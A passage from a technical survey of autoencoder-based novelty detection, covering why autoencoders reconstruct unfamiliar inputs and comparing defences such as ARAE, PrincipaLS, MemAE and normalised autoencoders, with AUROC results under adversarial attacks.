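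The gap is this large partly because of how Bouman and Heskes built the anomalies. A real 4 contains details that two numbers cannot record, so even the best-reconstructed training image has a substantial error. Images produced by the decoder lack these details. In the network trained on 0s and 1s, decoded images of a less common, slanted 1 also had errors below 0.1, far lower than the error of any real training image. Bouman and Heskes count those as harmless generalisation, because a slanted 1 is still a 1.

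An anomaly can pass without being reproduced exactly. The reported errors appear to be sums over pixels, since an average over values between 0 and 1 could not reach 8.47. If the reconstruction stays the same when the input changes slightly, any image within √8.47 − √0.014, or about 2.8, of the first anomaly has a lower error than every training image.

Whether the effect appeared depended on the digits and the random seed. In some runs, the areas of low error disappeared after one epoch (a pass through the training data) and returned after the next.

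In 2026, Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the network for 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on real digits. Its AUROC was 0.866, so it usually ranked out-of-class digits correctly despite the constructed anomaly. With a code of nine numbers, AUROC rose to 0.893. For other sets of known digits, the longer code gave an AUROC between 0.704 and 0.910, with a standard deviation of at most 0.016 over five seeds. AUROC can therefore be stable across seeds even if areas of false familiarity appear with some seeds and not others, so a stable score is not evidence that a network has no such areas.

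### Searching for missed novelties

Bouman and Heskes recommend checking every trained autoencoder for this behaviour. Their method can be made into a test that needs no out-of-class data:

1. Compute the errors of held-out in-class inputs and set τ so that 95% pass.
2. Choose a part of latent space to search. It should include M and a margin around it.
3. Decode each candidate code z into an input a = G(z), pass a through the network again, and compute r(z) = ‖a − G(E(a))‖².
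4. Compute D(z), the distance from a to the nearest training input. Keep the candidates with r(z) below τ and D(z) above D₀, the 99th percentile of the same distance for held-out in-class inputs.
5. Inspect what remains, since some of it may be rare but normal, like the slanted 1.

With a two-number code, a grid of 100 values per coordinate requires 10,000 decoded images. With a 100-number code, even two values per coordinate would require 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. For longer codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest projected gradient descent, the method used for adversarial attacks, applied to the code instead of the image. A suitable quantity to minimise is

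J(z) = r(z) + λ · max(0, D₀ − D(z))

where λ sets the penalty for staying close to the training data. After each step, the search returns any code that has left the chosen part of latent space to the nearest point inside it. It should start from many codes, including those of real out-of-class inputs if the designer has any.

Finding a novelty with low reconstruction error proves that the detector accepts it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The area of low error between the 0s and 1s was very small, and a coarse grid or a gradient search that stops at a local minimum could easily miss a similar one. The result also applies only to the weights tested, so retraining the network means repeating the search.

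Even an exhaustive search can fail to find missed novelties for two reasons. First, many inputs share each code, and Bouman and Heskes warn that a decoded image and a real input with the same code can have different errors. A missed novelty x lies within √τ of its reconstruction, but passing that reconstruction through the network again may give an error above τ, in which case step 4 discards the candidate. Candidates with a large D(z) are therefore worth inspecting even when r(z) is high. Second, the search excludes novelties close to the known class, such as a hairline crack in a metal part, because their D(z) is small.

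### Can an autoencoder learn to copy?

One proposed cause is that the network learns to copy its input, which You, Cui and colleagues (2022) call the "identical shortcut" in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*. They trained networks to reconstruct image features from a frozen backbone, using normal examples from all 15 categories of MVTec-AD at once. The AUROC peaked and then fell severely, even as the loss kept falling. Images rendered from the reconstructed features still showed the defects.

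Their explanation uses a single layer, y = xw + b, where w is a square matrix. Training can minimise the loss by moving w towards the identity matrix and b towards zero, so the layer reproduces defective inputs as well as normal ones. But when they trained a separate network for each category, AUROC kept rising as the loss fell. Their evidence for the shortcut therefore comes mainly from networks that must reconstruct many kinds of object, rather than from the one-class setting.

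Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that a small bottleneck prevents the shortcut. Suppose matrices W₁ and W₂ compress a layer of D numbers to d and expand it back to D. Copying requires W₁W₂ = I, which gives D² equations in 2Dd unknowns. They conclude that the network cannot copy if d is less than D/2.

The conclusion is right, but comparing ranks gives a stronger limit than counting equations. The product W₁W₂ has rank at most d, and the identity matrix has rank D, so exact copying is impossible whenever d is less than D. With D = 2 and d = 1, for instance, there are four equations and four unknowns but no solution. The counting argument also treats the bottleneck as linear, although the networks in the experiments had ReLU units there.

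A network can miss novelties without copying every input. The linear proof holds for any d, even 1, because it requires the network to reproduce only novelties that vary in the retained directions. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code partly to rule out copying, and still found anomalies that were reconstructed. Cai and colleagues accept that autoencoders with small bottlenecks reconstruct some abnormal regions, and attribute this to generalisation.

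They propose that the code should hold just enough information to describe normal images. Their 2024 results on chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and brain scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021) show how AUROC changed with code length:

| Code length | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
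| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Shortening the code from 128 numbers to 4 improved detection considerably on both X-ray collections but worsened it on Brain Tumor, where healthy images vary more. Cai and colleagues could find the best length only by looking at test results, which a designer with no example anomalies does not have. The kind of information in the code also matters. If a code records the size of the heart because healthy hearts vary in size, the decoder may be able to reproduce an abnormally large one.

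Near-copying occurs in networks with enough capacity. In 2026, Yamaç and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on sharp photographs. It reconstructed them with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 63.04 decibels, and the most strongly blurred ones with 62.72. Both correspond to a mean squared error of about 5 in 10 million if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Over 16 test settings covering noise, blur, rain and underwater images, its AUROC averaged 0.504, no better than chance. Near-copying is therefore a plausible cause of failure in wide networks, while networks with short codes fail for other reasons.

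### Shared low-level features

Images of very different things share similar edges and textures. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) argues that networks reconstruct unfamiliar images well because they have learned these common elements. The paper studies variational autoencoders with several layers of latent variables, in which the lowest layers encode fine detail and the highest encode more of the image's meaning. One such network, trained on Fashion-MNIST, reconstructed handwritten digits about as well as clothing.

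Havtorn and colleagues compared this network with another trained on digits by giving both the same images. The two networks' features correlated strongly in the early layers and less strongly in later ones. When they then withheld the detail in the lowest latent layers and let the first network fill it in from the layers above, its reconstructions of digits began to look like clothing.

They also measured the average number of bits the clothing network needed per pixel, where fewer bits mean that it rates the image as more probable:

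| Latent layers filled in from above | Clothing | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.317 |
| Lowest | 0.476 | 0.601 |
| Lowest two | 0.579 | 0.881 |

Withholding the lowest layer's own information raises the loss by 0.056 for clothing and 0.284 for digits, so the digits now have the higher loss. Scoring images by this rise gave an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.268 for the unmodified estimate. Havtorn and colleagues chose which layers to withhold based on AUROC on the digits, so the result is better evidence about the cause than about how well a detector would work in practice.

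These networks also had connections that bypass some latent layers, which let through more detail than a 100-number code does, but a one-class autoencoder may have a similar weakness with simple images. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.368 for a plain autoencoder on Camelyon16, a set of lymph node microscope images, so the network usually reconstructed abnormal tissue better than normal tissue. Less fine detail in the abnormal images would produce this result, as it did with blurred photographs, but the AUROC alone does not establish the cause.

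### The same failure in likelihoods

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by replacing reconstruction error with a likelihood, the probability density that a trained model assigns to an input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail in the same direction. They trained Glow, an invertible network that computes densities exactly, and measured bits per pixel value on unseen images:

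| Training data | Unseen images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases the model assigns a higher density to the unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-10-sized image with 3,072 values, the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. The reversal was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it.

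The reversal depends on which data the model learns. A model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more probable than house numbers. Havtorn and colleagues explain that a network trained on complex images learns varied low-level features that also suffice for simpler images, while the features it learns from simple images do not suffice for complex ones. Nalisnick and colleagues explain part of the gap mathematically, using the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. A narrow group of images can have high density under the model even though the model would almost never generate one, just as the small code in the 100-dimensional example had a higher normal density than typical in-class codes.

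Glow also shows that likelihood failures differ from reconstruction failures. The network is invertible and can recover every input exactly, so its reconstruction error would be zero for familiar and unfamiliar images alike. The high densities it assigns to house numbers cannot come from a decoder that can produce too wide a range of images, and limiting that range would not correct them.

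## Changing the encoder

The encoder determines which code the decoder receives, so changing it can reduce missed novelties. Some changes place the codes for out-of-class inputs outside M, which helps a detector that scores latent distance. Others keep those codes in M and make the detector more stable under small changes to the input. These changes suit a detector that scores reconstruction error, as long as the decoder turns every code in M into an in-class image. A change that improves one score can therefore ruin the other.

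### Training for a stable code

In *ARAE*, Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020) trained autoencoders to keep their codes stable when inputs are adversarially perturbed. They argued that ordinary autoencoders learn low-level features that can reconstruct almost any image, and that small perturbations easily disturb such features. Training against these perturbations should therefore leave mostly features specific to the known class.

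For each in-class image x, PGD first searches for the perturbation that moves the code furthest:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Let x* = x + δ be the result. Training then changes the network's weights to reduce

L = ‖x − G(E(x*))‖² + γ‖E(x*) − E(x)‖²

The first term rewards reconstructing the original image from its perturbed copy, and the second penalises any change in the code. Salehi, Arya and colleagues set γ to 0.1 throughout, and ε to 0.2 for MNIST and 0.05 for the other datasets. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and COIL-100 (photographs of 100 objects from many angles), the encoder had three dense layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, each followed by a sigmoid. For CIFAR-10 and the medical images, they used a convolutional network.

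Their main demonstration compares ARAE with a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove random noise from its input. They trained both models on handwritten 8s, then tested them on 1s. The denoising autoencoder reproduced the 1s, while ARAE turned them into 8s. For this demonstration, they also trained ARAE against rotations, shifts and perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

They also started from random noise and changed it step by step to lower the reconstruction error. The resulting images looked more like 8s with ARAE than with the denoising autoencoder. This resembles the search for missed novelties described earlier, but a few pictures cannot show how many low-error inputs remain.

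### How stability can bring codes together

Salehi, Arya and colleagues observed that the encoder can somewhat reduce the second term by mapping the whole input space into a compact part of latent space. Out-of-class codes then lie close to in-class ones, so the decoder is more likely to return an in-class image. The first term limits this compression because the decoder needs different codes to reconstruct different in-class images.

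In 2020, Park and colleagues expected out-of-class codes to land in M because deep encoders are vulnerable to small perturbations. In ARAE, training that makes the encoder less vulnerable to such perturbations also makes out-of-class codes land in M.

A two-pixel example shows one way this can happen. Suppose that in every in-class image the first pixel lies between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, like a background pixel that no 8 ever covers. Let the encoder be E(x) = x₁ + w·x₂ and the decoder G(z) = (z, 0). Every value of w gives perfect reconstruction of in-class images, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer one. But the worst perturbation within ε moves the code by ε(1 + |w|), so stability training favours w = 0. For the out-of-class input (0.5, 1), the choice of w makes a large difference:

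| w | Code | Latent distance from M = [0, 1] | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Stability training moves this input's code into M, so latent distance can no longer identify the input as novel. The reconstruction error also falls, but it stays high enough to detect the novelty.

Salehi, Arya and colleagues describe the compression in words but report no distances between codes, so their observation is weaker evidence than a measured share in M would be. The compression could also reflect a change of scale. If the encoder halves every code and the decoder compensates, reconstruction stays the same and the stability term falls to a quarter. Out-of-class codes are then closer to in-class ones in absolute terms but no closer relative to the in-class spread. Adding stability training to the system of Park and colleagues would be a cleaner test, because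 that system's latent loss makes in-class codes fill a cube of fixed size.

### Does ARAE detect more novelties?

On MNIST in 2020, ARAE improved on the denoising autoencoder and matched OCGAN's average:

| Network | AUROC, all digits | AUROC, 8 as the known digit |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.959 | 0.891 |
| ARAE, perturbations that target reconstruction error | 0.964 | 0.912 |
| ARAE | 0.975 | 0.924 |
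| ARAE, with rotations, shifts and other perturbations | 0.975 | 0.956 |
| OCGAN | 0.975 | 0.939 |

Training against perturbations of the code worked better than training against perturbations that raise the reconstruction error. Salehi, Arya and colleagues suggest that the decoder can partly cancel a perturbation of the code, so the reconstruction can stay stable even when the code does not.

ARAE averaged 0.936 on Fashion-MNIST. On COIL-100 it scored between 0.993 and 0.998 with one, four or seven known objects. Its CIFAR-10 average of 0.717 is much less informative because it leaves out the five classes on which ARAE scored below 0.6. Even on the other five, OCGAN did better, with 0.733.

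The medical results were higher than those of two competitors, OCGAN and LSA, an autoencoder that also estimates how probable each code is:

| Collection | OCGAN | LSA | ARAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT, haemorrhage | 0.512 | 0.816 | 0.848 |
| Brain MRI, tumour | 0.917 | 0.956 | 0.970 |

These collections have only about 100 healthy images each, and Salehi, Arya and colleagues trained on 90% of them. That left about ten healthy images for each test, so the standard error of the head CT result is roughly 0.05, and ARAE's lead over LSA could easily be due to chance.

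A later benchmark by Lo and colleagues also suggests that the benefit depends on the network. All detectors in it had the same convolutional layout, and ARAE barely outperformed the plain autoencoder on unaltered MNIST images. Its gains on Fashion-MNIST (0.892 to 0.901) and CIFAR-10 were larger but still modest.

### A stable code does not guarantee a stable score

Salehi, Arya and colleagues tested ARAE's resistance to attack on one class, the digit 8, and altered only in-class images. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1, AUROC was 0.76 for ARAE and 0.17 for LSA. The benchmark used a stronger attack with almost the same limit on MNIST (25/255, or 0.098), and ARAE's AUROC averaged only 0.133 over the ten digits.

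The benchmark differed from the ARAE test in several ways at once. It used another network and altered both groups of images. Its attacks also increased the distance from the reconstruction to the altered image, which is what the detector measures. The ARAE test used the distance to the original image, which Lo and colleagues found to be a weaker target.

Reconstruction error would be open to attack even if the code were perfectly stable, because noise in the input raises the error while the reconstruction stays fixed. A defence therefore has to make the errors of out-of-class images larger than those of noisy in-class images.

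### PrincipaLS

Lo and colleagues designed such a defence, Principal Latent Space (PrincipaLS), which projects every code into a space learned from the known class. They reasoned that a novelty detector needs to keep information only about that class, so it can tolerate far more changes to its codes than a classifier can.

Their encoder outputs a small grid, with a long vector at each position. If the number of channels doubles at each of the four layers, a 32 × 32 image becomes a 4 × 4 grid of vectors with 512 numbers each. PrincipaLS processes the grid as follows:

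1. A sigmoid limits every number in the grid to between 0 and 1.
2. The first projection replaces each of the 16 vectors by one number, its position along a single learned direction.
3. The second projection describes the resulting map of 16 numbers as a combination of eight learned patterns, which leaves eight numbers.
4. Two inverse steps expand these eight numbers to the map of 16 and then to the full grid.
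5. The decoder reconstructs the image from the expanded grid.

Both projections use principal component analysis. Their means and directions are moving averages, updated with each batch of in-class images during training and fixed afterwards. Lo and colleagues combine the projection with adversarial training, in which the network learns from in-class images that PGD has altered to raise their error.

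An example with a vector of two numbers shows how the first projection removes a perturbation. Let the learned mean be (0.5, 0.5) and the learned direction (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.9, 0.4) differs from the mean by (0.4, −0.1), so its position along the direction is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16. If an attacker changes the vector to (0.98, 0.34), the position is still 0.16, because the projection keeps only the part of a change that lies along the learned direction, and this change has no such part. The expanded vector is therefore (0.596, 0.628) in both cases.

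Lo and colleagues explain that projection also brings out-of-class codes closer to in-class codes, so the decoder tends to produce an in-class image and the reconstruction error is high. When 2 was the known digit, the defended network turned every image in their examples into a 2, even under strong attacks.

However, the projected codes lie in the same flat space as the in-class codes, but not necessarily among them. As with the linear detectors of Bouman and Heskes, an input can be inside that space and far from all the training data, although the sigmoid limits how far. The projection also removes any distance from the space, so a designer who wants a latent score has to measure that distance from the unprojected code. The distance between the code and its projection would be a natural choice.

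### Defended scores

The benchmark results from 2021 show AUROC under PGD, with both groups of images altered:

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.034 |
| ARAE without added defence | 0.133 | 0.262 | 0.087 |
| Plain, with adversarial training | 0.357 | 0.368 | 0.145 |
| Plain, with adversarial training and the first projection | 0.566 | 0.499 | 0.215 |
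| Plain, with PrincipaLS | 0.706 | 0.613 | 0.246 |

PrincipaLS roughly doubled the MNIST score of adversarial training alone and raised ARAE's score to 0.695. The attack still reversed the ranking on CIFAR-10 and on MVTec-AD's photographs of manufactured objects. PrincipaLS scored 0.243 on MVTec-AD.

PrincipaLS also slightly improved novelty detection on unaltered images. Without any adversarial training, it raised AUROC from 0.964 to 0.973 on MNIST, from 0.892 to 0.922 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.550 to 0.578 on CIFAR-10. This fits the idea that mapping out-of-class codes into the known space can help detect them, but the shorter code is an equally good explanation. The undefended grid holds 16 × 512 = 8,192 numbers, more than the image itself, while PrincipaLS passes on only eight. An ordinary autoencoder with an eight-number code would be a useful control.

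Keeping more information weakened the defence. When Lo and colleagues kept 64 directions instead of one in the first projection, AUROC under attack on MNIST fell from 0.706 to 0.557, while AUROC on unaltered images barely changed. Keeping too little also weakened it. AUROC under attack was 0.549 when they kept one pattern instead of eight in the second projection.

The defence is less helpful against an attacker who only wants to hide novelties. When Lo and colleagues altered only the out-of-class MNIST images, the plain autoencoder scored 0.939 and PrincipaLS scored 0.881. The advantage of PrincipaLS on MNIST comes from attacks that alter in-class images. When only those images were altered, it scored 0.905 and the plain autoencoder scored 0.167.

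### Attacks that target the defence

A defence may appear strong because the attack was not designed for it. Lo and colleagues therefore tested two adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the projection P. Let z be the code of the altered image, z₀ the code of the original, and x̂ the reconstruction of the altered image x. The attacks maximise

A: y‖x̂ − x‖ − λ‖P(z) − z‖

B: y‖x̂ − x‖ + λ‖P(z) − P(z₀)‖

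As before, y is 1 for in-class images and −1 for out-of-class images. Attack A searches for codes that the projection leaves almost unchanged. Attack B is designed to move the projected code away from its original position. Both were weaker than ordinary PGD, and AUROC rose as the weight λ increased.

Two unsuccessful attacks do not rule out a better one. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger support with a rerun that used 1,000 PGD steps and ten random starting points. With the same limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PrincipaLS scored 0.236, close to its original 0.246.

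Lo and colleagues also report that PGD moved the codes of PrincipaLS about a thousand times less than those of other defences. Part of this difference may come from scale, since PrincipaLS bounds its codes and removes most of their variation. A fairer measure would divide the movement by the typical distance between two in-class codes.

### Encoders that preserve distance

ARAE and PrincipaLS both make out-of-class codes more like in-class ones. Distance-preserving encoders are designed to do the opposite, so that when an input differs from the training data, its code also differs from the training codes. The two best-known methods, DUQ and SNGP, were developed for classifiers.

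DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) scores an image by how close its features lie to the centre of each class. Let s(x) be the sum of these closeness scores. DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the training loss:

λ(‖∇s(x)‖² − 1)²

This is the two-sided penalty that improved uncertainty estimates in the experiment with two crescents. But it applies only at training images, and it constrains the total response rather than the response in each direction. For example, the function s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ satisfies the penalty perfectly because its gradient has length 1 everywhere, but it doesn't depend on x₂.

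SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) builds the constraint into the layers. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, h(x) = x + g(x), and spectral normalisation limits how far g can stretch distances. If that limit is a number c below 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

The residual connection prevents a layer from merging two different inputs. Without it, only an upper bound would remain, and a layer could map every input to the same point. But the guarantee weakens with depth. For ten layers with c = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.5¹⁰, so a distance may shrink to about a thousandth of its original size.

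In the 2021 study by van Amersfoort and colleagues, networks with constraints of this kind had much better detection, but they were trained with labels, which rewarded learning the differences between ten classes. Training a one-class encoder doesn't reward learning what separates trucks from horses.

Results are much weaker for a one-class detector with only an upper bound. OCSDF, a 2023 method, learns a signed distance to the boundary of the known class with a network that never stretches distances. When Mirzaei and colleagues reran it, its AUROC on MNIST was 0.955 for unaltered images and 0.608 under PGD with a limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.571 to 0.229. With this bound, an attacker can still change the score of a CIFAR-10 image by up to about 1.7, as calculated earlier, so the bound helps only if in-class and out-of-class scores are further apart than that.

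### What a bottleneck can preserve

Any continuous encoder with a bottleneck must map some different inputs to the same code, by the topological argument given earlier. SNGP's inequality does not contradict this, because it relies on residual connections, which require a layer's output to have as many dimensions as its input. At least one layer must shorten the vector for the encoder to get from 3,072 numbers to 100, and the lower bound fails there. An encoder without a bottleneck can preserve every distance, but a decoder can then reconstruct any input, so reconstruction error no longer identifies novelties.

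The limit applies to all possible inputs, and a detector will receive only some of them. A 100-dimensional cube has enough room to keep many millions of photographs apart, but it is hard to choose which differences to preserve when the training data include only one class.

In an accurate linear autoencoder, each difference between a novel input and the training class appears either in the latent distance or in the reconstruction error, depending on whether the code keeps the direction of that difference. Suppose the training class is trucks, which vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a horse lies 2 units from the average truck along it. If the code keeps this direction, the horse's code is 20 standard deviations from the in-class mean, but the decoder reproduces the difference, so the reconstruction error doesn't rise. If the code discards the direction, the horse's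 code looks normal and the squared error rises by 4.

Training for reconstruction keeps the directions in which trucks vary most, but a horse may differ from trucks mainly in other directions. To use latent distance, a designer would have to reserve part of the code for directions in which trucks hardly vary. Preserving distances in those directions moves out-of-class codes outside M, where the decoder has not been trained and may extrapolate. A distance-preserving encoder therefore needs a latent score, either alone or combined with reconstruction error, as in Denouden and colleagues' method.

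### Robust detectors since 2024

Some recent detectors still follow ARAE's reasoning. *ARTA* (2026) trains a time-series detector together with a generator that learns which few parts of the input to disturb. Training the detector to ignore these disturbances is again meant to make reconstruction error a more reliable sign of normality. Removing the adversarial training made detection worse.

Most of the recent image detectors covered here have no decoder and use artificial anomalies during training. This directly trains the encoder to separate known from unknown images, and it lets adversarial training cover attacks meant to hide anomalies. RODEO uses a diffusion model to turn real in-class images into similar images outside the class, such as a screw into a nail or a broken screw. A classifier then learns to recognise the generated images as an extra class, while PGD alters both the real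 and generated images.

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that these artificial outliers must be close to the known class. Suppose in-class values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and real outliers have mean 4 and the same spread. A classifier trained on outliers with mean 4 puts its boundary at 2. An attacker who can move every value by 0.5 can then put about 7% of each group on the wrong side. Training on outliers with mean 8 moves the boundary to 4, and the same attacker can put about 69% of the real outliers on the in-class side.

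RODEO performed well on small images. Under a PGD attack with 1,000 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, its AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.946 on MNIST and from 0.874 to 0.702 on CIFAR-10. It hardly detected the fine defects in MVTec-AD, even without an attack.

In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) designed a detector for such defects. They distort a small rectangle on the object in a normal photograph, so they know where the artificial defect lies. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, learns under attack to label each patch as normal or defective. An extra loss term makes each patch draw on more of the others, which Nafez and colleagues argue makes the network harder to attack. Removing this term lowered AUROC under attack on MVTec-AD from 0.711 to 0.607.

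The published MVTec-AD scores look comparable only until one checks the attacks:

| Detector | Unaltered | Attacked | Limit ε | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipaLS | 0.638 | 0.106 | 8/255 | 1,000 |
| RODEO | 0.615 | 0.149 | 2/255 | 1,000 |
| RODEO | 0.615 | 0.049 | 8/255 | 1,000 |
| COBRA | 0.891 | 0.751 | 2/255 | 20 |
| PatchGuard | 0.881 | 0.711 | 8/255 | 1,000 |
| Frozen DINOv2 with purifier | 0.977 | 0.762 | 8/255 | 20 |

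COBRA, the detector from *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025), has a higher score under attack than PatchGuard, but the attack on it had a limit only a quarter as large and used far fewer steps. PatchGuard's score never fell below 0.692 under other attacks. Its robustness lowers its score on unaltered MVTec-AD images, where several undefended detectors exceed 0.99. One of them, PatchCore, fell from 0.991 to 0.039 under the same attack.

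The last row comes from *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025). Their detector uses a frozen DINOv2 backbone. It stores the patch features of four normal photographs and scores a new image by how far the features of its most unusual patches are from the nearest stored ones. Without a defence, a PGD attack reduced AUROC from 0.975 to 0.258.

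Khan and Krawczyk add a small network, the purifier, that learns to convert the features of perturbed normal images back into the original features. The defence also takes the median score over several slightly shifted copies of the image. The score fell from 0.762 to 0.671 when the attack also accounted for the shifts and the purifier. Because nearest-neighbour distances give poor gradients, the attacks used a trained approximation of the distances, and an attack on the exact distances might do more damage.

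Both the purifier and PrincipaLS move features towards the known class, but whether this helps detect novelties depends on the score. It helps PrincipaLS because the reconstruction error rises when an out-of-class code moves into the known space. With a nearest-neighbour score, the same movement would hide the defect. The purifier learns only from normal images, so its training loss does not determine what it does to defective ones. In practice, it seems to have hidden few defects. On unaltered images, AUROC fell by 0.017 on VisA and 0.024 on MPDD, two other collections of industrial photographs, and rose slightly on MVTec-AD. A measure of how well the detector locates defects fell further on MPDD, from 0.905 to 0.844.

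## Changing the decoder, the training data or the score

A more stable encoder doesn't prevent the decoder from reproducing out-of-class inputs. OCGAN and Park and colleagues' DCAE address this by training the decoder on random codes from M. Other designs restrict the codes that reach the decoder, raise the error on inputs that the network should not reconstruct, or combine reconstruction error with another score.

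### Restricting the decoder to stored prototypes

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, placed a memory between the encoder and the decoder. Their memory-augmented autoencoder, MemAE, stores N vectors m₁ to m_N, which it learns from in-class data along with the network's weights. It processes an input as follows:

1. Compute the code z = E(x) and its cosine similarity cᵢ to each stored vector.
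2. Turn the similarities into weights, wᵢ = exp(cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ).
3. Set every weight below a threshold to zero, and rescale the others so that they sum to 1. Thresholds between 1/N and 3/N work well.
4. Decode the weighted average Σ wᵢmᵢ instead of z.

Replacing each code with a weighted average of stored vectors prevents unlimited extrapolation. The weights come from cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, so the codes (1, 1) and (100, 100) have the same weights and the same reconstruction. The average also cannot lie further from the origin than the furthest stored vector, so the decoder never receives a distant code.

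Without the threshold, every reconstruction would blend all the stored vectors. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so no raw weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another, and with 100 stored vectors the largest possible raw weight is about 7%. Gong and colleagues warn that complex blends can reproduce anomalies. They also add a training term that favours using few vectors.

They tested MemAE on images and on surveillance videos of pedestrians, in which vehicles and fights, for example, count as anomalies. Their AUROCs from 2019 show small but fairly consistent gains:

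| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Ped2 | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.962 | 0.571 | 0.917 | 0.810 | 0.697 |
| Memory, without the threshold or extra training term | 0.973 | 0.606 | 0.929 | 0.821 | 0.688 |
| MemAE | 0.975 | 0.609 | 0.941 | 0.833 | 0.712 |

On Ped2, an ordinary autoencoder with a penalty on large code values also reached 0.929, so the memory without sparse weights did no better than a much simpler change. According to *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection* (2020), the theoretical reasons why memory helps are still unclear.

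The memory adds almost no running time, since MemAE and the plain autoencoder each took about 0.026 seconds per video frame. The main drawback is worse reconstruction of the known class, because a limited set of stored vectors cannot represent every normal variation. Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues found in *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies* (2021) that MemAE distorted some normal parts of Ped2 frames as well as the anomalies. Gong and colleagues report stable results on Ped2 once the memory is large enough.

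MemAE can still reconstruct a novel input that resembles a blend of known prototypes. If a code is equally similar to two stored vectors, both can pass the threshold, and their average may decode to something outside the class. In the video version, each stored vector describes a small part of the scene, so the decoder may assemble an unfamiliar object from familiar parts.

### Raising the error on inputs that the network wrongly reconstructs

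An ordinary autoencoder's loss doesn't change if the network also reconstructs out-of-class inputs. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, changed this by turning the reconstruction error l(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−l(x)/T) / Ω, where Ω = ∫ exp(−l(x)/T) dx

T is a positive constant, and Ω makes the total probability equal 1. Training the normalised autoencoder, or NAE, minimises the negative log-likelihood of in-class data:

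L = (mean of l(x) over in-class data) / T + log Ω

The first term is the usual reconstruction loss. The second grows whenever the network reconstructs other inputs well, because every input with a low error adds to Ω.

For example, suppose there are only three possible inputs, with A in-class and B and C out-of-class, and let T = 1. If the errors of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 3, then Ω = 1 + 1 + e⁻³ = 2.05, and the loss is log 2.05 = 0.72. If training raises the error of B to 3, the loss falls to 0.09. An ordinary autoencoder would have a loss of zero in both cases, because its loss includes only the error of A.

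For images, nobody can compute Ω directly, but its gradient requires only samples from the model's own distribution. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of in-class images x and compute their errors.
2. Start from random codes and move each in small, noisy steps towards codes whose decoded images have a low reconstruction error.
3. Decode the resulting codes and continue the search among images in the same way. Call the results x′.
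4. Update the weights along the gradient (1/T) × (mean of ∇l(x) − mean of ∇l(x′)), which lowers the error on x and raises it on x′.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble the search for missed novelties described earlier, but here the network also learns from the samples found. As training succeeds, the samples x′ come to look like in-class data, and the two parts of the gradient cancel.

Normalisation also rules out the unlimited extrapolation that Bouman and Heskes proved for linear autoencoders. If the error is zero along an endless line, exp(−l(x)/T) stays close to 1 in a tube around the line, so its integral Ω is infinite. Yoon and colleagues work out the linear case for data centred on zero and a code at least as long as the input, where an ordinary linear autoencoder would copy every input. The best NAE is then a normal distribution with the covariance of the data, so its reconstruction error is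 proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance in input space and rises in every direction.

The gains in 2021 were much larger than MemAE's, but the tests were different. In the MNIST tests, Yoon and colleagues treated nine digits as known and one as novel, which makes it easier for an autoencoder to build the novelty from known parts:

| Known data | Novel data | AUROC, plain autoencoder | AUROC, NAE |
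|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST without 1 | 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| MNIST without 9 | 9 | 0.537 | 0.934 |
| MNIST, average of ten tests | The digit left out | 0.677 | 0.955 |
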